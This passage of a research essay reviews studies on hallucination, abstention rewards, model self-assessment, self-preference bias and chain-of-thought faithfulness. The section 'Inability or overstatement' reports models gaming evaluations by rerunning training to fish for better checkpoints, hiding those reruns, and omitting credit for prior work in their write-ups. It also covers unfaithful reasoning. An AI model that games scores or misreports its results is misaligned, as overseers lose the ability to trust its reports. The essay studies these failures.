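The two studies count against the claim that the same process produces both true and false statements. A correct answer about Jordan and an invented sport for Batkin involve different internal activity, and the difference influences whether the model answers. However, the signal tracks familiarity. Hicks and his colleagues could fairly reply that recognising a name is very different from caring whether a sentence about it is true, and the Karpathy case supports that reply.

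In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what determines whether a model answers a question or refuses, using ten small open models from five developers. They gave the models answerable and unanswerable questions, including some about passages that lacked the necessary information. Just before a model wrote its first word, they compared its strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin a refusal. This comparison correctly predicted whether it would answer or refuse in 97.6% of cases.

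On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. They also tended to refuse about a third of the questions that did have answers. Parts of the network that promote answering mostly act in earlier layers, while parts that promote declining mostly act later, often too weakly to reverse the outcome. Amplifying the answering parts tenfold almost eliminated needless refusals, but amplifying the declining parts even a thousandfold did not eliminate the unsupported answers.

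Nguyen and colleagues describe models that build up a tendency to answer before anything restrains it, whereas Anthropic's researchers describe a model that declines unless something overrides the refusal. Both descriptions may be right, since the studies used different models, questions and methods. In both, the model contained information that should have stopped it from answering but didn't. A small classifier that used signals from the relevant parts of the network chose correctly whether to answer 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own tendencies did, and it cut needless refusals from 32% to 12.7%.

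### What happens when developers reward "I don't know"

If a model only produces text that sounds right, rewarding "I don't know" should make it use the phrase more often, but there is no obvious reason it would do so on the questions it would have got wrong. If models guess because guessing is rewarded, changing the reward should make them decline when they are unsure. If an internal signal determines whether a model answers or declines, the same reward should help only as far as that signal is accurate, so false statements about familiar names should be the hardest to remove.

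The way a model is rewarded during post-training affects how often it declines to answer. *TruthRL* (2025) compared two reward schemes. When the reward depended only on whether an answer was right, the model almost stopped declining. When it received 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, it still declined some of the time.

In this kind of training, the software samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Under right-or-wrong rewards, declining and answering wrongly both score 0, so neither is reinforced. If another sample in the group is right, declining falls below the average and becomes less likely. These rewards therefore discourage declining in some groups and never encourage it. Deducting a point for errors changes this, because declining then scores higher than a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) points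 out that this scheme sets a confidence threshold of 0.5, as shown in the second row of the table above.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, with a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know", the small model Qwen-3-4B declined 41% of a set of medical multiple-choice questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3% of the total. If it had declined at random, wrong answers would still have made up at least 19% of the total. The model was therefore declining mainly where it would have made a mistake, which is hard to reconcile with complete indifference to being right. A defender of the bullshit thesis can reply that the model was only pursuing the reward. But if pursuing a reward can make a model decline in the right places, then indifference to truth doesn't have to make it unreliable.

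In the same study, the method failed with Granite-3.3-2B, a weaker model, which went from almost never declining to declining every question as the reward for doing so rose. A model that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones would be expected to do this, because its best policy is either to answer everything or to answer nothing. On open-ended questions, the rewards did not reduce false answers, mainly because the model so rarely said "I don't know" that training had little to reinforce.

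*KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" that can occur early in training, when many groups of samples contain only errors and refusals. Training then pushes the model towards refusing before it has had a chance to find right answers. Once every sample is a refusal, they all score the same and learning stops. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives such collapses mathematically and presents them as a caveat to Kalai's proposal. The best behaviour does score highest under the proposed rule, but training may not reach it.

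Leading models still state many falsehoods on difficult factual tests. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that GPT-5 still hallucinates, though significantly less than earlier models, especially when it reasons first. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions, so longer chains of thought do not reliably prevent hallucination.

The website Live in the Future reports that in 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right on a knowledge test by the testing company Artificial Analysis, a record at the time. The company also recorded a "hallucination rate" of 86% for the model, which is the share of the remaining 43% of questions that it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. GPT-5.5 therefore answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and declined only about 6%.

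GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%. It would have averaged 0.20 points per question if 1 point were deducted for each error. With 3 points deducted, it would have averaged −0.54, and a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. GPT-5.5 might have declined to answer more often if the instructions had mentioned a penalty. OpenAI has since released newer models. The test was also hard, so its results are a poor guide to how often people get false answers to everyday questions.

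### Whether hallucination is mathematically inevitable

Live in the Future also describes GPT-5.5's result as "structurally inevitable" and says Kalai's paper explains why. But Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program that uses a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the list is correct, the program never states a falsehood.

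Their theorem does not rule out such a program, because its δ is large. They call a model with a small δ "calibrated", but this means only that its output matches the training text in one respect. Users care about a different kind of calibration, that of the model's stated confidence. A chatbot that declines to answer more often than people do in its training text matches that text less closely but serves its users better.

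Other proofs are meant to cover every language model. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) define hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and the correct output, as determined by a computable function. They show that no model can learn all computable functions and conclude that any model used as a general problem solver will hallucinate.

A standard way to prove such results is to list all the possible models and define a "truth" that differs from the first model's answer on question 1, the second model's answer on question 2, and so on. Every model on the list then gets at least one question wrong.

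The conclusion that hallucination is inevitable is much weaker than it sounds. It requires only one mismatch with the correct output, so it is compatible with a model that errs once in a trillion questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this distinction in its title. The definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the correct output is something else, although admitting ignorance isn't saying something false. And the argument applies to every computer program, including any that understand their subject, so it can't show that a lack of understanding causes hallucination.

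Some definitions lead to the strange result that a model can hallucinate while stating something true. *Innovation* (2026) describes an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala in which a fact is a statement that can occur in the kind of documents the model learned from. By that standard, a model trained only on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it correctly disproved a famous conjecture, because the disproof wouldn't be in Wikipedia.

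In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura (2026) works out how much of the impossibility remains when a system may decline to answer. He counts only a wrong "yes" or "no" as a hallucination. Classical results show that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop running, so a system that has to answer yes or no every time must sometimes be wrong. A system that may decline can avoid all errors by declining everything. The interesting question is how much it can answer without ever being wrong.

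Even then there is a limit. Imamura shows that no program can reply to every statement of arithmetic while answering "yes" to all those that a standard set of axioms proves and "no" to all those it refutes. This holds even if the program may give any reply, including "I don't know", to statements the axioms leave undecided.

The difficulty is knowing when to give up. A program could search through all possible proofs and would eventually find one for each provable or refutable statement, but it would search forever on an undecided one. If it stops after a fixed time and declines to answer, it will miss statements whose proofs take longer to find. Simpler subjects, such as arithmetic with addition alone, don't have this problem because a method exists that settles every statement in them.

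Most versions of the claim that hallucination is inevitable don't apply to a system that can say "I don't know", but such a system has to leave some questions unanswered. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about encrypted messages. A model that can't decrypt a message in any reasonable time doesn't have to invent its contents, because "I don't know" is a valid reply.

These limits matter little for an airline's chatbot. Customers ask it about fares and refunds, and a finite set of rules covers most of their questions. The chatbot could avoid false answers by declining every question, but the airline would then have to pay people to answer them. How many questions the chatbot can safely answer depends on how well it can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

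## Whether models can judge their own answers

Predicting a failure, detecting an error and correcting it are separate abilities. Many people who call language models unreliable blame the lack of a check more than a lack of understanding. They think a model never evaluates its statements, so it couldn't catch a mistake. Whether they are right depends on which of these abilities they mean by evaluation. The girl who writes 52 − 38 = 26 might realise before she starts that she never learned to borrow from the next column, and ask for help. If she doesn't, she can still add 26 and 38 afterwards, get 64 instead of 52, and conclude that her answer is wrong. But she can't learn from this check alone how to subtract correctly and get 14, and if she uses the same rule again, she will get 26 again.

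A chatbot that could predict its failures could pass hard questions straight to the airline's staff. If it could only detect errors after writing an answer, the airline could still hold back the answers it flagged. But a chatbot that rewrote its answers without being able to detect which were wrong might do more harm than good.

### Early experiments on self-assessment

Language models have shown some ability to predict their own success. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to estimate, from a question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly. They also had models write an answer and then judge how likely it was to be true. Larger models did better at both. Models could still predict their success to some extent on new kinds of question before answering, but their estimates were less well calibrated.

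Correcting answers proved harder. Jie Huang and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), asked models to review their answers for problems and answer again, without outside information about whether the first answer was right. GPT-4's accuracy on school arithmetic problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89% after two. Some earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, but their software compared each answer with the answer key and asked for a revision only if it was wrong.

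A simple formula shows how a review can lower accuracy. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, f the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

(1 − a)f − as

The more accurate a model is, the better it has to be at detecting its errors before self-correction is worth trying. If a review fixes 40% of wrong answers and makes 5% of right ones wrong, a model that starts at 50% accuracy rises to 67.5%. A model that starts at 95% falls to about 92%, because it has far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. It would have to fix 95% of its errors to break even. A review that consults the answer key leaves every right answer alone, so it cannot lower accuracy.

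*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of this research, which found no consensus that models reliably fix their mistakes without an outside signal.

### Reasoning models that go back over their work

Huang and colleagues tested models that had little training in reviewing answers. Reasoning models get such training indirectly. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained mainly by rewarding correct final answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Nobody showed the model how to check its work, but as training went on, it wrote longer chains of thought and more often went back over earlier steps and tried other approaches. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

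Some of that rise may come from the model getting more answers right the first time. But training that rewards correct final answers also favours reviewing that fixes more answers than it spoils. Huang's experiments came before most models had this kind of training, so they can't show that language models are inherently unable to correct themselves.

In another sign of improvement, the reasoning models in the potemkin study rarely contradicted themselves when they judged their own examples, although it is easier for a model to be consistent than to be correct.

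Training of this kind works best where software can check the final answer. A research plan has no known correct answer to check against, which may be why newer models seem to revise less in open-ended work. In Epoch AI's November 2026 tests, Hong found that the models tended to rely on their first attempts at research tasks.

Models can also give up on good ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models had to develop a new post-training technique. Claude Fable 5.1 began to implement a published technique that works, which it had probably seen, but gave up after several negative experiments. It may have made a mistake in the implementation. If so, its experiments gave it a reason to stop, but it failed to find the mistake.

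### Training models to predict their own accuracy

A model that reports 90% confidence might be responding to something about its own state, or it might have learned that it usually does well on similar questions. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) investigated which happens when models learn to predict their own accuracy. The researchers used 10 open models and multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic, with four or ten options. The models had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought, so the researchers could read off the probability that a model gave to each option. They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the correct option.

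First, each model received a question with its options and had to state, as a percentage, how likely it was to answer correctly. It gave this estimate before answering so that it couldn't inspect an answer it had already written. The estimates had almost no correlation with the models' accuracy (0.04 on average).

The researchers then trained a copy of each model to predict the original's accuracy, and tested it on topics left out of the training. For example, the science training covered biology, law and physics, among others, and the test covered computer science, history and philosophy. On the test topics, the average correlation with accuracy rose to 0.73, with increases for every model on every set of questions.

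The comparison may overstate the effect of training, because the original models wrote their estimates as text, while the researchers used a probe to read the trained copies' estimates from their activations. The trained copies also could no longer answer questions, so each is more like a forecaster built from the model than a model judging its own answers.

The forecasters turned out to rely on two signals. One was accuracy itself. The other was output consistency, a measure of how concentrated the model's answers are:

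consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, −Σ p log p. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly over the options and 1 if it puts everything on one of them. Suppose a question has four options and B is correct:

| What the model does | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks B | 1 | 1 |
| Picks B or C with equal probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
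| Picks among all four at random | 0.25 | 0 |
| Always picks C | 0 | 1 |

A model that always picks the same wrong option is as consistent as one that always picks the right option. A forecaster that bases its confidence on consistency therefore gives the first and last rows the same high confidence, even though the answers in the last row are always wrong.

Yax and colleagues found this pattern in the medical questions. They trained a copy of Qwen3.5-9B on subjects such as surgery and pharmacology and tested it on ophthalmology, physiology and skin diseases. The model's confidence correlated more closely with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was about right on questions it reliably answered correctly, but far too high on many it reliably got wrong. Its confidence never fell below 25%, the score for random guessing, although the model did worse than that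 on many questions.

On arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The researchers suspected that the arithmetic test was closer to the training questions, since the forecaster was trained on easy additions and harder multiplications before it was tested on easy multiplications.

To check, they tested every forecaster on every set of questions. The confidence of forecasters trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. The confidence of those trained on science or medicine tracked consistency on every set, including arithmetic. Across more than 38,000 individual questions, the less a question resembled those in training, the more closely confidence matched consistency instead of accuracy.

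The forecasters picked up the consistency signal early in training. In science and medicine, they later learned how well the model did on individual training questions, but this didn't carry over to the test topics.

Yax and colleagues compare following consistency to looking inward, and following accuracy to watching someone else. A teammate who knows from experience that a quiz player always confuses the Baltic capitals may predict that mistake better than the player can. But if the teammate has only heard her answer geography questions, that experience won't help when the quiz turns to opera, while the player can still notice that she is torn between two composers.

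The forecaster might detect consistency simply by reading the answer that the network is about to give. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiments with the probe halfway through the network. The average correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, and the forecasters largely stopped following accuracy on arithmetic, but they still followed consistency. Well before it produces an answer, the network therefore contains usable information about how consistent its answers will be.

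Knowing how firm a model's answers are can make a system more reliable and still miss its worst errors. Suppose a model gives firm answers to 800 of 1,000 questions and gets 720 of them right. On the other 200 it guesses among four options and gets 50 right. A forecaster that sees only how firm the answers are can assign 90% confidence to the first group and 25% to the second, and be perfectly calibrated. If the model declines to answer when its confidence is below 50%, it avoids 150 of its 230 errors. The other 80 are firm answers, and no confidence threshold can separate them from the 720 firm answers that are right. The same forecaster will also be badly overconfident in a new subject where only 60% of firm answers are right.

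A language model contains some information that bears on whether its answer is right. The evidence better supports a narrower criticism, that this information concerns how far the model agrees with itself, which is a good guide to the truth only where the model is usually right. Yax and colleagues point out that training text contains false statements, and that a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. They suspect that errors of this kind can't be detected from information inside the model.

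The study covers a narrow range of cases. Most of the models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and the researchers compressed them to fit on a single processor. One of the arithmetic questions was 48213 × 87, which few people could answer without working it out. A reasoning model could do the multiplication twice by different methods and find that a confident first guess was wrong. The findings are probably a better guide to factual recall than to arithmetic, because thinking for longer doesn't supply a missing fact.

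People's confidence has similar faults. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Baptiste Caziot and Pascal Mamassian, which found that people's confidence in what they see depends more on how consistently they would give that answer than on whether it is right. In 2008, the psychologist Asher Koriat found that on general-knowledge questions most people get wrong, those who chose the popular wrong answer tended to be more confident than those who chose the right one. For example, many people are sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Confident errors are therefore poor evidence that a system lacks something people have.

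A mistake can do more damage when a chatbot makes it than when an employee does. Ten employees on an airline's help desk are unlikely to all make the same mistake about refunds, so a customer who calls twice may get the right answer. A chatbot that has the refund policy wrong will repeat the mistake in every conversation.

### Information that the output leaves out

A model may also contain better information about an answer than its words or output probabilities convey. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Hadas Orgad and colleagues trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether its answer was correct. When they sampled many answers to the same question, the probe could often pick out the right one even if the model usually answered wrongly. However, probes trained on one kind of task often did badly on another, so they had not detected a general signal for truth.

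In *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) set up an artificial task in which they knew exactly which facts a model had learned. They assigned a five-digit code to each of 1,600 invented identifiers and trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to recall the codes. Before this training, the model declined to give codes for unfamiliar identifiers. Afterwards, it made up codes for them, sometimes assigning almost all its probability to particular digits.

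The model's activations differed between these inventions and real memories. When the model recalled a code it had learned, its internal state settled near a position associated with that code, whereas the state usually stayed further away when it invented one. Liang and colleagues could use the distance to the nearest learned position to reject the inventions without rejecting any correct answer. A filter based on how spread out the output probabilities were would also have rejected the vast majority of the correct answers. The researchers found the same separation for ordinary factual questions, using the model without any added training.

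Differences in training may explain why this result seems to conflict with the Yax study, in which concentrated answers were a fairly good sign of knowledge. Liang and colleagues had trained their model to produce a code whenever it saw an identifier, which probably encouraged it to invent codes confidently. Yax and colleagues did no further training on the models that answered the questions.

Distance from learned facts also can't show whether those facts are true. If the researchers had taught the model a wrong code, its state would presumably have settled near that code just as firmly. The method detects missing knowledge, as do the signals for familiar names that make a chatbot decline to answer, so it would miss a false belief about refunds.

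For a model to judge its own answer in a sense that matters for reliability, the information in its activations has to affect what it does, for instance by making it decline or check again. Researchers can measure such information even when it has no effect on the model's behaviour. The invented codes show that training can break the link between the information and the behaviour while leaving the information in place.

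### Preferring one's own work

Much office work has no single right answer, so whoever does it has to judge its quality. Hong found in November that the models Epoch AI tested preferred their own output to better human work. An agent with this preference will stop revising too early because it overrates its own work.

A chart from Epoch's October tests is an example of what such an agent might overlook. Hong and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphic style and asked it to design a graphic. It put too much information in the graphic, while a designer at Epoch given the same task drew a clean, simple chart. Checking the facts wouldn't have caught the problem, because a chart can be hard to understand even when every number on it is correct.

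*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that models vary widely in how much they favour their own answers. Each of the 20 models tested compared pairs of equally good answers, one of which was its own. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other answer and three showed no clear preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers.

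Some apparent self-preference comes from difficulty in judging answers. A model that can't solve a problem is also likely to misjudge solutions to it, and may pick its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) allowed for this by using answers from models of similar ability as a baseline. On a set of mathematics problems, the correction removed nearly 99% of the measured self-preference on average. On multiple-choice exam questions, a strong preference remained, and it was significant in seven of the 11 models. Self-preference is also harder to find where instructions leave little room for taste. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* reports little or none in four models that revised texts to meet checkable instructions.

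*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews this research and concludes that the effect is real but small, and that style accounts for most of it. One study it describes found that models gave higher scores to text they found predictable, whoever wrote it. The paper's own analysis found that models shared a preference for text written by language models, with no detectable extra preference for their own.

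That offers another explanation of Epoch's result. A model that prefers its own report to a better one by a person may favor the way language models write. A tester could check this by having it compare the human report with one by a different model. If it prefers the other model's report too, asking a second model to review the first model's work will not remove the bias, because both probably favor the same style.

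### Inability or overstatement

An agent that submits bad work with a glowing summary may have missed the problem, or it may have seen the problem and left it out of the summary. The test described by Owen and Bye provides unusually good evidence for the second possibility. Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a technique for post-training. It then compared the results with a recently published technique that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the published technique's gains after an adjustment for speed, and Fable 5's method achieved none.

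Both models reported inflated results. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score, on average, about 1.5 points above the method's true mean. A researcher who didn't know this might report the best run in good faith.

Owen and Bye write that the transcripts show both models recognised that the reruns would falsely raise their scores and went ahead anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all. Both models also barely acknowledged the existing work their methods were based on.

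GPT-6 Astra did something similar in a later run. It based its method partly on the published technique, which it had probably memorised, and searched the code it had been given for the technique's name, but it didn't mention the technique in its write-up.

Owen and Bye consider the reruns a likely case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. They leave open whether the models were cheating deliberately, confused or behaving incoherently. Whatever the cause, both models had correctly identified the flaw and still reported misleading results, so better evaluation would not necessarily have prevented the failure.

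Training could produce this behaviour if graders see only the final report and give higher marks to reports of success. A model would then get no credit for reporting that its method had failed, just as it gets none for answering "I don't know" on most tests. This explanation is plausible, but Epoch's results don't establish it.

GPT-6 Astra's misreading of the missing answers in its pilot experiment looks more like a failure to detect an error. That diagnosis would change if the transcript showed that the model had suspected its own length limit was the cause. Finding no sign of that suspicion would be less conclusive, because a chain of thought can leave out things that influenced the answer.

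A tester can also show the model the same work in a new conversation, attribute it to an unnamed colleague, and ask what is wrong with it. If the model now finds the flaw, it could detect it all along, and something about reporting on its own task interfered. If it misses the flaw again, it probably can't detect it. The tester has to hide that the model wrote the work, since *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* cites evidence that merely labelling a text as the model's own changes the score.

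Another test is to reward a model for admitting flaws in its work. If the model can detect its errors but has been overstating its results, it should start to admit flaws in the parts that are actually flawed. If it can't detect its errors, it will also admit flaws more often, but more or less at random.

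## What written reasoning and internal circuits show about how answers are produced

Reasoning models write out their working in a chain of thought. This text can reveal more than the answer alone, provided that it reports the process that produced the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful to the degree that it does so. They can test faithfulness by changing the text to see whether the answer changes, or by examining the network's activations while it runs.

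Chains of thought can leave out information that a model used to reach its answer. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites experiments in which Chen and colleagues put hints in the prompts of reasoning models. In some settings, models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

### Dots in place of reasoning

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, replaced the chain of thought with a row of dots. The task was to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, counting only the last digit of each column's sum. For example, 10, 73 and 27 do, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. On lists of 12 three-digit numbers, a small network that had to answer immediately was right 66% of the time, little better than guessing. A network given dots between the question and the answer got every list right.

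Each dot gives the network another position at which to compute. It can add the first number to the second at one dot and the first to the third at the next, and a later layer can look for a number that completes a pair. The networks learned to do this only if half their training examples spelled out the sums of pairs. Those trained only on dots stayed at about 71% accuracy, no better than networks without dots. Dots also didn't improve the performance of Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, commercial models of the time.

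Some larger models now benefit from dots without special training. Brauer and colleagues gave models chains of equations to solve without written working. For example, a model might be given ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21 and have to find 3da − 79. Dots raised accuracy from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. The gains were much smaller on some other tasks, and a third large model, Qwen 3 480B, did not improve at addition.

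The researchers could also read intermediate results, such as the 81 in this example, from the activations at the dots. An automated method recovered such values in 82% to 94% of cases. When they copied the activations at the dots from one question into another, the model sometimes gave the first question's answer. So a model that writes only dots may still go through steps, as it did in these cases, though a reader could not have known this from the text.

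### Search records from the wrong maze

Kambhampati's group tested working that was full of detail but described the wrong problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained networks to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The working consisted of records from A*, a standard search algorithm that always explores the available cell with the lowest

f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start to the cell and h is the number of steps from there to the goal if there were no walls. The record lists each cell as the algorithm adds it or finishes with it, so a program can check every entry.

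One network trained on 500,000 mazes with their solutions but no working. Another received the correct records as well. For a third, the researchers swapped the records around, so that each described a search through some other maze. The networks solved these shares of new mazes:

| Working in the training data | Same kind of maze | Mazes with short dead ends | Mazes with long corridors | Caves with loops |
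|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct records | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Records from other mazes | 83.3% | 85.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

The third network wrote an invalid record every time and then usually found the path. The network can't have got the path from the record's content, so the record probably served the same purpose as the dots. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency in the written working matters more than correctness. As they swapped a larger share of the records, accuracy first fell and then recovered.

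Rewarding correct paths did not make the working more accurate either. For a network trained on caves with correct records, these rewards raised the share of caves it solved from 56% to 89%, while the share of valid records fell from 81% to 43%.

These results show that a network can produce correct answers without meaningful working, but not that a network with correct working ignores it. In the second row of the table, 97.7% of the correct paths through the same kind of maze came with flawless working, where a single illegal entry counted as a failure. A more direct test would be to change part of the working and see whether the answer changes.

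### Steps that leave the answer unchanged

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, ran such a test on large open models solving mathematics problems. They took a chain of thought, slightly changed the numbers in one step, and made the model answer immediately after that step. Then they measured how much the change affected the probability of the answer the model had originally reached. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The step's score is the average of the two effects:

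score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose that changing a step lowers the probability of the original answer from 90% to 70% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 40% to 30% when they are not. The step's score is the average of the two drops, ½(0.2 + 0.1), or 0.15. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less.

By this measure, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Some steps in which a model appeared to check its work were decorative too. When the researchers introduced an error earlier in the text, the model could write a correct check and still give the wrong answer, so the sentence "let me verify this" may not mean that verification happened.

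The researchers could delete the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps and keep most of its accuracy. When they deleted the highest-scoring steps instead, accuracy fell quickly.

The figures may overstate how much of the text is useless. The score measures a step's effect on an immediate answer, so it can miss a step that mainly helps the model write a better one later. The deletion test can miss such steps too, because the model wrote the remaining steps with the deleted ones in context and might not have written them otherwise.

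### When the written steps are needed

Dots can't replace written steps on some problems. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence before it produces a token. Dots add positions that can work in parallel, but they don't add layers. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and describes a thousand swaps. A model can keep track by writing down where the ball is after each swap, because each written token goes back in at the first layer. Pfau and colleagues explain that, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, dots can't give a network this ability, even if their number grows as a fixed power of the problem's length. The limit concerns problems of growing length, so a large network might still follow a short series of swaps without writing anything.

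In a simple case, the text also follows the computation closely. Brauer and colleagues found that when DeepSeek V3 solved the chains of equations with written working, each intermediate value appeared in its activations just before the model wrote it down. When dots replaced the working, the values were spread over the whole row of dots, much as they would be if the model were answering at once.

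The content of a chain of thought affects a model's answer, so the text does more than give the model room to compute. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, gave five open models each other's chains of thought for medical calculations, after removing any stated answers. Sharing text raised the models' agreement from 25% to as much as 66%, though they often agreed on a wrong answer. OpenThinker-7B got 24% of the problems right with its own working and 44% with that of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 43% to 24% when it used the working of a much smaller model. Intermediate results in the text may have nearly given some answers away, but even then the content would have affected the answer.

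The maze experiment is a poor guide to whether ordinary language models use their chains of thought. Training on swapped records does not reward a network for using their contents, whereas ordinary models learned from text in which the working usually fits the problem.

### Retrieval or reasoning

Kambhampati compares the intermediate text to mumbling words to jog one's memory. Related words may help even if they don't form an argument. Under his hypothesis of approximate retrieval, the text makes the model more likely to produce something close to a solution it has seen. In *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), his group objects to treating "aha" in a chain of thought as a sign of sudden insight, because writing it adds one token to the network's input and leaves the network itself unchanged. The group does not dispute that intermediate text improves performance.

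Under this hypothesis, success should decline as problems become less like the training examples, and a longer chain of thought need not mean a harder problem. The maze experiments support both predictions for small networks. The rank correlation between the length of the network's chain of thought and the difficulty of the problem was 0.98 on familiar mazes and 0.02 on mazes of a new kind.

If a model reasons "like a human would", as Sébastien Bubeck says of OpenAI's model, changing a crucial step in its reasoning should change its answer. The results for the high-scoring steps in Zhao's study are consistent with this. The model should also be able to produce a long, coherent argument on a problem with no close precedent, and the unit distance proof is consistent with that. But outsiders have only a summary of the chain of thought behind the proof, so they can't change parts of the original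 to see which ones mattered.

Despite their different language, Kambhampati and Bubeck both regard reasoning models as language models with further training, as Quanta Magazine points out. Neither thinks the models contain a separate reasoning device, and both accept that the results are real. Pavel Izmailov, of New York University and Anthropic, doubts that rewarding correct answers encourages faithful chains of thought.

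Both descriptions are too vague to settle much. If "approximate" retrieval can combine distant pieces of the training text into a new proof, it is hard to say what would count as reasoning instead. People's accounts of their own thinking are also a weak standard for judging a model's explanations. Kambhampati's group cites a 1977 study by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson to support the view that explanations given afterwards may reveal little about how someone reached an answer. An unfaithful explanation therefore doesn't prove that a model isn't reasoning, since people may give unfaithful explanations too. Examining what a network computes when it answers a particular question is a better way to make progress.

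### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers developed a method called circuit tracing to study how a language model produces an answer (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing*). A single neuron in a model often responds to many unrelated things, so they train a substitute for part of the network, built from features that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to the others and to the answer, and keep only the main paths. These paths are a hypothesis about the original model, which they test by suppressing or replacing features in that model and checking whether the answer changes as expected.

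Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in which they also traced the "can't answer" features. When the model adds 36 and 59, it works along two paths at the same time:

1. Features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" activate a feature for a sum near 92.
2. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums, which gives a total ending in 5.
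3. The two results together favour 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The trace showed the two paths instead. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them through a separate process.

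The example also shows that a single error may not reveal which method produced it. If the estimate on the first path were too low by more than about 5, the model would probably answer 85. A teacher would assume that a pupil who wrote 85 had forgotten to carry, and the model's own explanation would seem to confirm this. More errors could distinguish the two methods. Forgetting to carry always makes the answer too small and happens only in sums that need a carry, while a bad estimate could also make the answer too large and could occur in any sum.

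The model also uses its table of one-digit sums outside explicit arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for 6 + 9 active when the model was predicting the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume appeared in 1995, 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When they replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

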